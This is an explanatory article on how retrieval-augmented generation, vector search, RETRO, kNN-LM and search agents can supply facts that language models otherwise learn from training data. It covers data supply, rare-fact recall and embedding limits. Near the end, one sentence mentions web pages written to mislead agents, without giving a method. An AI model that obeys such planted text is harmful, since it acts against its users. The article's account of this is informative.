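# Retrieval and agent architectures as a substitute for training data

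## What do language models take from training data, and why look for an alternative?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on trillions of words, many of them copied from public websites, and most of what the model can later state without help comes from that text. Retrieval systems and agent architectures can supply at least some of this information when someone asks a question, by fetching a document, a database entry or a page of search results and giving it to the model before it answers. A model that can look things up might need less training text or work with older text, and its developers might be able to leave out text that they have no clear right to use. These possible benefits are separate, but people often conflate them.

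### Pretraining, loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the training text into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, counts about 0.8 English words per token. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next in the text slightly more probable.

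*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights (also called parameters) and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means its weights were adjusted roughly 350,000 times or more. The finished model contains weights and no library of documents, although researchers have recovered some training passages from the output of such models. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without consulting a document.

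Training drives down a quantity called the next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the real text. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of one quarter at every step, the loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain as a blind pick among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and two perplexities are comparable only when both models cut the text into tokens in the same way.

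Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it is a poor guide to factual knowledge. In a sentence that gives the year a village bridge opened, a model can predict most of the tokens from grammar and common sense, and only the year requires knowing the fact. A model can therefore reach a good perplexity while getting nearly every such year wrong.

### What a training collection contains

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, says the training data is usually a cleaned copy of a large part of the web, plus code repositories and digitised books. Web data makes up over 95% of the 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo-Mix-1124, an open collection that *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents for its own collection, with special attention to scientific papers and technical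 reports.

Training collections have grown fast. In 2022 the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The Chinese developer Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek's two models of 2026 took 32 and 33 trillion. Some recent collections are smaller, such as the 8.2 trillion tokens that *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives for a model from the South Korean company SKT. These counts are only roughly comparable because developers use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer, but its developers estimate that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the others they compared.

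Training data is also no longer always written by people. SKT generated synthetic text with its own models and other developers' open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists the released pretraining data for its open models by type. Web and question-answering text makes up 5.3 of about 21.6 terabytes, and most of the rest is worked reasoning, code tasks, planning, games and rewritten text. Scraped pages are therefore a minority of the released data by size, although file sizes do not show how often the model saw each part. DeepSeek filters batches of automatically generated pages out of its web data to lower the risk of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on the output of other models.

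Outsiders can check little about what language models are trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. Developers stated the size of the training data for 37 of them, but met the audit's standard for breaking the data down by subject area for only three, and by language for only two. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but its later reports have no equivalent. Developers of closed models usually keep the detailed composition private too. Outsiders can therefore find out how often a given fact occurs in a model's training text only for the few models with open data.

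### Language, skills and facts

A model gets at least three things from its training text: command of language, skills such as working through a calculation, and facts. These overlap, since a medical diagnosis takes all three. The distinction still matters because a retrieved passage can supply a fact but not fluency.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example of a model that had stored the text of a rule in its weights but could not reliably apply it. OpenAI's GPT-3 could complete the school acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but it gave the value of (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

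The same paper introduced MMLU, still one of the most common tests of language models. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and similar free sources. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Untrained crowdworkers scored 34.5%, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%. MMLU tests knowledge and problem-solving together, so it is hard to tell from a score how much each contributed.

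SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is much narrower. It has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Question writers at OpenAI checked four model responses to each question, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main metric, an F-score, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Declining to answer therefore lowers the score less than a wrong guess does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, but Claude declined about a third of the questions,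 so their F-scores were closer, at 35.0 and 38.4.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels and heavy repetition in the original SimpleQA, including 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. A related test, FACTS Parametric, uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a model has probably seen those answers in training, so a wrong answer suggests a failure of recall.

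DeepSeek's two models make a useful comparison on these tests because they differ in size but trained on nearly the same amount of text. Flash has 284 billion weights and Pro has 1.6 trillion. The scores below are percentages, measured straight after pretraining.

| Test | What it asks for | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short, obscure facts | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | Hard questions with answers in Wikipedia | 33.9 | 62.6 |
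| TriviaQA | Older, easier trivia | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 |

Having nearly six times as many weights improved skill a little and recall of obscure facts a lot. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 87% or 90% has little room to improve. The seven-point gain on MATH shows that size does help with harder reasoning. Still, the pattern holds after the later stages of training, when the models can reason at length before answering. With maximum effort, Flash and Pro score 94.8 and 95.2 on a hard mathematics contest, and 34.1 and 57.9 on SimpleQA Verified. Longer reasoning raised both models' factual scores somewhat but did not close the gap between them.

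### Why rare facts are hard to learn

The TriviaQA row is a clue to what goes wrong, since facts that many pages repeat get into the weights of both models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this repetition on models with public training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The count is rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample had relevant information. Accuracy still rose strongly with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and over 55% when ten thousand did.

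Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare things simply because those questions are harder. People with the background text at hand did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had covered but changed little on rare ones, because the original model had already failed most of those. This is good evidence that repetition in the training text causes recall.

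Scraping more text is not an easy solution. Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from a collection five times as large. Different collections also cover the same facts, so a new crawl mostly adds more copies of what is already common. Across five collections, the rank correlations for the number of documents supporting each question ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

The other candidate solution was to make models bigger, but two groups working at the same time disagreed about how much this helps with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen, Asai and colleagues, introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Nearly all the improvement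 from size was on popular subjects. Kandpal's group found that size did help with rare facts, but so slowly that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters (their paper gives both figures) to match people or a strong specialised system.

Those extrapolations have turned out to be poor forecasts, though the effect behind them remains. In DeepSeek's own comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 75.6% of SimpleQA Verified, whose questions were chosen for being obscure and difficult. Size is not the only thing that has changed, since DeepSeek's Flash slightly outscores the company's previous base model on the same test, 30.1 to 28.3, with well under half the parameters. Mallen and colleagues had suggested that larger models can recall less popular facts. The newer results fit that well, except that the popularity threshold has fallen further than they expected.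 Models still have trouble with facts below it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes persistent failures on infrequent, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge.

When Kandpal's group gave smaller models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, the disadvantage on rare questions disappeared. This is one reason to have models look facts up.

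### How much text is left

The other reason to look for an alternative is that the supply of text is limited. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough to train on, and it accounts for developers being able to train a model on the same text several times with little loss. If trends continued, they expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). The date depends on how developers spend their computing power. Many train a smaller model on more text than is most efficient for training, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Doing this by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027.

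An earlier Epoch forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Two findings then changed the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly raised it by another factor of two to five. The 2024 figure was still in use in August 2026, when *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cited Epoch for the view that the supply could run out within six years.

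DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of Epoch's central estimate and a third of its low one. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek's total includes code and may include synthetic text, while Epoch counted human writing. Still, it suggests that no general shortage of text had stopped the developers who publish their figures. Using up the stock was also unlikely to halt progress suddenly. In Epoch's model, progress can continue for a while by training larger models on a fixed stock of text, and its researchers expected synthetic data and more efficient training to sustain progress after that.

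### Four kinds of dependence

"Needing training data" can mean four different things, and an everyday request illustrates each.

A chatbot can write a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler even though no single document contains that letter. It learned to do so from a very large amount of text. This dependence on the amount of text is a bigger problem for some languages than for others. Stan reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, and that big Chinese platforms such as WeChat do not share their data with outside developers.

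Some questions require recent information. If someone asks which pharmacy is open this Sunday, a model whose training text ends last winter cannot have learned the answer, however much text that training included.

A cook wants a recipe from a cookbook that is still in copyright. The text is old enough to be in the training collection, but the developer may not be allowed to use it. This dependence on legal status also covers publishers' stated wishes, whether or not they prove legally binding. Restricted text can also be rare. Haas and colleagues removed 809 of 2,664 questions, about 30%, because their source pages belonged to publishers that had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. They noted that the answers to such niche questions might exist on very few websites.

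The remaining case, the village bridge from earlier, is an example of dependence on memorised facts. A resident asks when the bridge opened. The answer is old, free to use and printed on a local history page, but the model gets it wrong because that page was one among billions in its training data.

Evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others. SimpleQA includes only questions with answers that do not change and that a person could have found by the end of 2023, so even a perfect score would not show that a model's knowledge is current. A chatbot that looks up the bridge's opening year correctly still needed training on trillions of tokens to understand the question. A licence to fetch a newspaper's articles today does not settle whether the developer had the right to train on them two years ago.

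## How does a model look up text while it answers?

A model that never learned what year a village bridge opened can still answer the question if software finds the local history page and adds the right passage to the model's input. The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A retriever searches a datastore, a collection of text outside the model, and copies the best matches into the model's context, which is all the text in its input at one time. The model's weights do not change. Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders have to split the datastore into pieces, convert the pieces into numbers and index them.

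### Comparing a question with a passage

A web page usually covers too many subjects to match one question closely, so software divides documents into chunks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG and divided Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) split articles by section and kept passages under 200 words, which produced 37 million passages from Wikipedia. It added 350 million more from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Short chunks match more precisely but can lose their context. For example, a chunk about a bridge that begins "It opened in 1874" is hard to find if the bridge's name appears only in the previous chunk.

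An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the text. Developers train the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the same kind of model embeds it too, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

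cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the question about the bridge has the vector q = (2, 1, 2), so |q| = 3.

| Chunk | Vector | Length | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
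| Local history of the bridge | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Survey of the county's bridges | (6, 3, −2) | 7 | 11 | 0.52 |
| Menu of the pub by the bridge | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |

For the local history, the inner product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine similarity of 8 / (3×3), or about 0.89. The survey has the largest inner product only because its vector is long. Lewis's group ranked chunks by inner product, but nearly all the best current retrieval models scale their vectors to length 1, which makes inner product and cosine similarity the same.

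Keyword search, an older method, scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for chunk length. Keyword search is good at finding unusual names, such as that of a small village, but it cannot match "opened" with "inaugurated". Embeddings can match those words but may confuse two villages with similar histories. A system can run both searches and merge the results.

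### Searching and storing billions of vectors

Comparing the question with every vector in the datastore gives exact results but is slow. In *The Faiss library*, Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used open-source package from Meta that avoids most of these comparisons, but sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour as a result. Their rule of thumb is that this approximate search becomes necessary above about 10,000 vectors.

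In one common design, the inverted file, software groups the vectors into clusters in advance and stores the centre of each. A search compares the question with all the centres and then looks only inside the closest clusters. With N vectors, K clusters of equal size and P clusters searched, the number of comparisons is

K + P × N/K

The number of comparisons is smallest when the number of clusters, K, is the square root of P × N, where P is the number of clusters searched and N is the number of vectors. For a million vectors and 16 clusters searched, the best choice is 4,000 clusters of 250 vectors each. The search then takes 4,000 + 16 × 250 = 8,000 comparisons, less than 1% of the million needed to check every vector. The search misses the best chunk if that chunk is in a skipped cluster. Searching more clusters makes this rarer but takes longer.

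The main alternative is a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, so a search can move step by step towards the question. Lewis's group used this kind of index. Douze and colleagues say that graphs suit collections of up to about a million vectors but take too long to build beyond ten million, and that the largest collections need compression and clusters.

Storage is easy to estimate. For a datastore of one trillion tokens in chunks of 256 tokens, with 1,024 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number:

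- 1 trillion ÷ 256 ≈ 3.9 billion vectors
- 3.9 billion × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 8 TB
- 3.9 billion × 96 bytes ≈ 375 GB, if software compresses each vector to 96 bytes

Product quantisation is the usual way to compress vectors this much. The software might reduce each vector to 960 numbers and divide these into 96 groups of ten. For each group it stores one byte, which identifies the closest match in a list of 256 typical groups. The compressed vectors are approximate, so many systems use them to find a shortlist and then rescore it with more precise vectors.

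Going from 2,048 bytes to 96 is a 21-fold reduction. Izacard and colleagues tested a smaller reduction, shrinking their combined index of Wikipedia and web pages from 587 GB to 50 GB, about twelvefold, without serious loss of accuracy. The text also takes up space, but it can be stored on cheaper disks, while a fast vector search needs the index in memory.

Douze's group describes a much larger index, with 1.5 trillion vectors at 54 bytes each, which takes up 83 TiB and answers a query in about a second. At 96 bytes per vector, an index of 33 trillion tokens of text, the amount DeepSeek used for its larger model, would need only about 12 TB. Storage is therefore unlikely to stop developers from keeping a collection of that size outside the model.

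### Choosing the passages and writing the answer

The retriever embeds the question and the chunks separately, so it never compares their wording directly. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate and scores how well they fit. It could, for example, give a low score to a passage that gives the opening year of a different bridge. Rerankers are too slow to run over a whole datastore, so they score only the candidates that the first search returns. They are also optional, and Lewis and colleagues got the best results then published on several question sets without one.

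The system then puts the top passages into the context. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple pipeline of this kind. Its retriever uses the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a compressed Faiss index, and the pipeline places five passages before the question. Five was a compromise, based on a small pilot, between finding the answer and using up the context.

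Lewis's group described the whole process as a single probability. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a retrieved passage. Then

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top few passages. In words, the probability of an answer is the average of the probabilities that the model gives it with each passage in turn, weighted by how relevant the retriever considers that passage. The retriever's weight p(z | x) is proportional to e raised to the power of the inner product of the two embeddings. Suppose the local history gets a weight of 0.7 and the county survey 0.3. If the model gives "1874" a probability of 0.9 after reading the history and 0.2 after reading the survey, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

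This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that one passage supports the entire answer. Another variant, RAG-Token, takes a new weighted average at every token, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. In an example about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had the most influence when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the choice of passage hardly mattered, because the model could complete the title from its weights.

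Knowledge stored in the model's weights also helped when retrieval failed. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A correct answer from a RAG system therefore may not have come from the datastore.

Many later systems, including that of Singh and colleagues, put all the passages into the context together instead of calculating the sum. This is simpler, and it lets the model weigh the passages itself and combine facts from several of them. The reliability of the answers depends partly on how well the model does this and how often it misuses a passage.

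### Three places where retrieved text can enter

RAG adds text to the model's input. Two other designs add it at the output or inside the model.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, worked on the output. Their design, kNN-LM, stores an entry for every token in a text collection. The key of each entry is a vector that the language model itself computes from the preceding words, and the value is the token that came next. When the model is about to write a token, the software finds the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current one and checks which tokens followed them. Each neighbour gets a weight of e raised to the power of minus its distance, so close matches count most. Adding up the weights for each token gives a second set of probabilities, and the software mixes the two:

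p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

If the model gives "1874" a probability of 0.02, the neighbours give it 0.8 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.215. The best λ was 0.25 when the model had trained on the kind of text in the datastore, and 0.65 when the datastore covered a subject area new to the model.

This lowered perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore held only text the model had already trained on. Only part of the gain is evidence for retrieval. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval, by combining two internal representations of the input. It also found, surprisingly, that approximate search worked better than exact search.

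The design also needs a lot of storage. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes, but a datastore of a trillion tokens would have one entry per token. The keys alone would take 64 TB, compared with 375 GB for the chunk index above.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) presents RETRO, which brings retrieved text into the model's inner layers. RETRO divides the input into chunks of 64 tokens and searches the datastore for similar chunks. It retrieves each match with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, because the continuation of a similar text is often a good guide to what comes next. A small extra network encodes the retrieved text, and the main model uses the result while it writes the following chunk.

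The connection between the two is called cross-attention. At each position, the model has a list of numbers h for the current token and a table Y with one row for each retrieved token. It calculates

CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

where K, Q and V are matrices that the model learns in training. The part in brackets scores how well each retrieved token matches the current one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of information from the retrieved tokens, which the model adds to its own calculation. RETRO does this in every third layer from the sixth onwards. Each chunk attends only to the matches found for the chunk before it, so the cost grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text.

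| Design | Where the text enters | What a search returns | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Input | Passages | None needed |
| kNN-LM | Output probabilities | Single next tokens | None, but the software needs its internal vectors |
| RETRO | Inner layers | 64-token chunks with continuations | Extra layers and training |

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes RAG as still the dominant approach. This is probably partly because RAG works with any model that accepts text, while RETRO and kNN-LM need access to the inside of the model. Speed was not the main obstacle to using RETRO, which could search 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds.

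### Training the retriever and the model together

A retriever trained separately may return passages that look similar to a question but do not help answer it. Paying people to label useful passages is expensive. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, used the language model's own success as the signal. They hid names and dates in sentences and had the model fill the gaps with the help of retrieved passages. The probability formula is the same as the one for RAG, but the sum in principle covers every passage in the datastore. Each training step then changes the relevance score of a passage z in proportion to

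r(z) = [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

In the bridge example, the local history gets (0.9 / 0.69 − 1) × 0.7 = +0.21 and the county survey gets (0.2 / 0.69 − 1) × 0.3 = −0.21. A passage moves up the ranking if it makes the right answer more likely than the average passage does, and down if it makes that answer less likely.

Training the retriever together with the model presents two practical difficulties. First, an untrained retriever returns irrelevant passages, so the model learns to ignore them and the retriever gets no useful signal. In REALM, Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever to find the document that a given sentence came from. Second, every change to the embedding model makes the stored vectors out of date. REALM re-embedded the entire datastore every few hundred steps, in a separate process alongside training. Lewis's group kept the document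 vectors fixed and trained only the part that embeds questions.

Atlas tested these choices more systematically, comparing four ways to train the retriever from the language model's behaviour. Izacard and colleagues chose perplexity distillation, which trains the retriever to rank passages by how probable each one makes the correct answer. The scores below are averages over three tasks (answering questions, checking facts and holding a conversation), after further training on 64 or 1,024 examples per task.

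| Pretraining | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval at any stage | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| No joint pretraining with retrieval | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Retrieval with a fixed retriever | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Retriever trained by perplexity distillation | 45.7 | 51.0 |

Most of the improvement came from pretraining the language model with retrieved passages in its input. Training the retriever as well added 3.5 points with few examples and nothing with many. Izacard's group concluded that joint pretraining mainly teaches the language model to use what it retrieves. Re-embedding the 37 million Wikipedia passages every 1,000 steps added about 30% to the computation. In later training on few examples, updating only the question side of the retriever avoided this extra computation and scored slightly higher than updating all of it.

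### What a single vector cannot represent

Most retrievers give each chunk one vector, and there is a mathematical limit on what this can achieve. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions an embedding needs if every possible set of k documents is to be the top result for some question. They also required a clear margin. Every document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, with all vectors scaled to length 1. For n documents, the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

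C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, or d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Two questions with different top sets must have vectors at least 2γ apart, so a ball of radius γ around one question does not overlap the ball around any other. All of these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes gives the limit. If there are more sets than balls that fit, some combinations of documents can never come up together with the required margin, whatever the question and however good the training.

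The limit is very mild for pairs of documents. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, and with γ = 0.1 the formula gives 13.1 / 2.4, or about 5.5, so six dimensions might be enough. But returning any set of 1,000 documents from ten million takes at least 4,257 dimensions, slightly more than the 4,096 in the largest embeddings researchers commonly use.

In practice the limit seems to be tighter. Weller and colleagues dropped the text and let an optimiser place the vectors freely. Representing every pair among 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem requires only four. Extending the curve from these small experiments, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions can handle all pairs among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million. This is a very long extrapolation, and it depends on how good the optimiser is.

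*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) offers a more encouraging theoretical result, that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the size of the data. This is compatible with Weller's theorem, in which a tenfold increase in documents adds only about two dimensions if the model must retrieve pairs of documents and ten if it must retrieve sets of ten.

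The margin also matters a great deal. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) explains the classical result that any number of points can be arranged in h dimensions so that, for every group of up to h/2 points, some direction singles out that group. Four dimensions would therefore be enough for every pair if no margin were required. But the differences between scores would be tiny, and compressing the vectors could easily erase them.

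To test real embedding models, Weller's group built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?". Each question has exactly two correct documents, and the questions cover nearly all the pairs that 46 of the documents can form. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only those 46 documents, the best embedding model ranked less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two.

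These scores show that the models had not learned to use the dimensions they had, which is a different weakness from the one the theorem describes. The optimiser could represent all the pairs among 46 documents in 12 dimensions, and the models that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096. Training on similar questions barely helped, raising the share of correct documents in the top ten from almost nothing to 2.8%. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) also separates capacity from learning, treating geometric capacity as only an upper limit on what a single-vector retriever can do.

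These two weaknesses matter little for the question about the village bridge, which one good passage can answer, but they matter for questions that combine conditions, such as a request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. The correct documents for such a request may have little else in common.

Each of the known remedies has a cost:

- **Keyword search.** BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, because it effectively has a separate dimension for every word. When Weller's group replaced the items in the 46-document version with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one embedding model.
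- **Several vectors per document.** The retriever keeps a vector for each token and matches each part of the question separately. *OmniEVIE* (2026) writes the score as Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, vⱼ⟩: for each question token i, take its best match j in the document, then add up the results with weights w. A model of this kind did much better than single-vector models on LIMIT but was still far from solving it. According to *NeoMME* (2026), some patterns of relevance need an exponentially large single vector but only a moderate number of smaller ones. The price is storage that grows with the number of tokens, and slower scoring.
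- **Rerankers.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and got every answer right. But a reranker can only choose among documents that an earlier search has found.

### Retrieval or a very long context

Gemini's perfect score raises the question of whether a retriever is necessary. Some models accept about a million tokens, enough for a small company's manuals or a shelf of books. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes pasting an entire collection into the prompt and letting the model find the relevant text. This avoids bad chunk boundaries and failed searches, but it works only for collections that fit, and a datastore of a trillion tokens is a million times too large.

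The other problem is the amount of computation. A million-token context is about 780 times as long as five 256-token chunks, which total 1,280 tokens. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons rises about 600,000-fold. Newer designs reduce this number, but the model still has to process all the text. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) adds that a longer context is more likely to contain irrelevant material, and that models often do worse on long inputs in practice than in controlled tests. A long context also doesn't make a model's information more recent unless someone supplies new text.

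*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* summarises the comparisons so far as showing that reading everything is generally more accurate when cost doesn't matter and the text fits in the model's context. Long contexts do best when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, as in a summary of a whole case file, while retrieval does best when the answer is in one or two places, provided the search finds them. Questions with such localised answers include what year the bridge opened and most of the short factual questions in tests such as SimpleQA.

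A system can also decide for each question whether a few retrieved passages are enough or the model should read the full source. In the comparisons that *RAGSmith* reviews, systems that did this came close to the quality of long contexts at a much lower cost. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) has the language model make this choice before any search. More elaborate retrieval does not always give better results. When researchers gave different pipelines the same number of tokens, a well-tuned single search could match systems with several stages.

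## What do agents add to a single lookup?

A single lookup works when one passage contains the answer and the question resembles that passage. Suppose someone asks for the birthplace of the founder of the ironworks that supplied the village bridge. A biography of the founder may never mention the bridge, so a retriever is unlikely to rank it highly, and a better query would need the founder's name, which the question doesn't give. The system has to search, read what it finds and use that to choose the next search.

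An agent is a model that works in steps like these. The software around it, called the agent scaffold or harness, runs the searches and other actions the model requests and adds the results to the model's context.

### The loop, step by step

The model itself can only write text. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe a simple way to turn that text into searches:

1. The model reasons in writing about what it still needs to know, then writes a query between two special markers.
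2. The software pauses the model at the closing marker, sends the query to a retriever and pastes the top passages into the context.
3. The model reads the passages along with everything before them, and writes either another query or an answer.
4. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence telling it to think again. The question about the ironworks might go like this, with invented names:

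| Query | What comes back | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwork supplier of the village bridge | A local history that names the Dunmere Ironworks | Looks for the founder |
| Dunmere Ironworks founder | A page about another Dunmere, in a different county | Adds the right county and tries again |
| Dunmere Ironworks founder, with the county | A trade directory that names Josiah Penhale | Looks for his birthplace |
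| Josiah Penhale ironmaster born | An obituary that gives Truro | Answers and stops |

The question needs three searches that depend on each other, and one of them took two attempts. The model's weights supplied the plan and the judgement that the first Dunmere was the wrong one, but no facts about the bridge. If the model had accepted the first Dunmere, it would have looked up the wrong person next, and mistakes like this can build up over a long run.

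Scaffolds often add rules about when to stop. The scaffold in *Harness-1* (2026) allows 40 turns and shows the model how full its context is, with instructions to start finishing above 75% and to end the search above 90%. It also keeps a list of up to 30 useful documents outside the model's context.

In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations in a text-only browser. They trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then on human judgements of which of two answers was better. A year later, Yao, Zhao and colleagues showed with ReAct that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get a model to alternate between thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia pages, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model reasoning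 from memory, with 27.4% of answers correct compared with 29.4%.

### What each layer supplies

Search and browsing tools supply facts that are too recent or too rare for the model to have learned. Browsing also reaches text that a search engine doesn't return, such as the later pages of a long document or the results of filling in a form. However, some web pages contain text written to mislead agents.

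With databases and code execution, an agent can work out answers that may not be written down anywhere. Perhaps no web page states how many of a county's bridges opened before 1880, but an agent with access to the council's register can count them with one query. Code also lets an agent search text without an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches a document collection directly with terminal commands, so it can look for an exact name and avoid the limits of giving each document a single vector.

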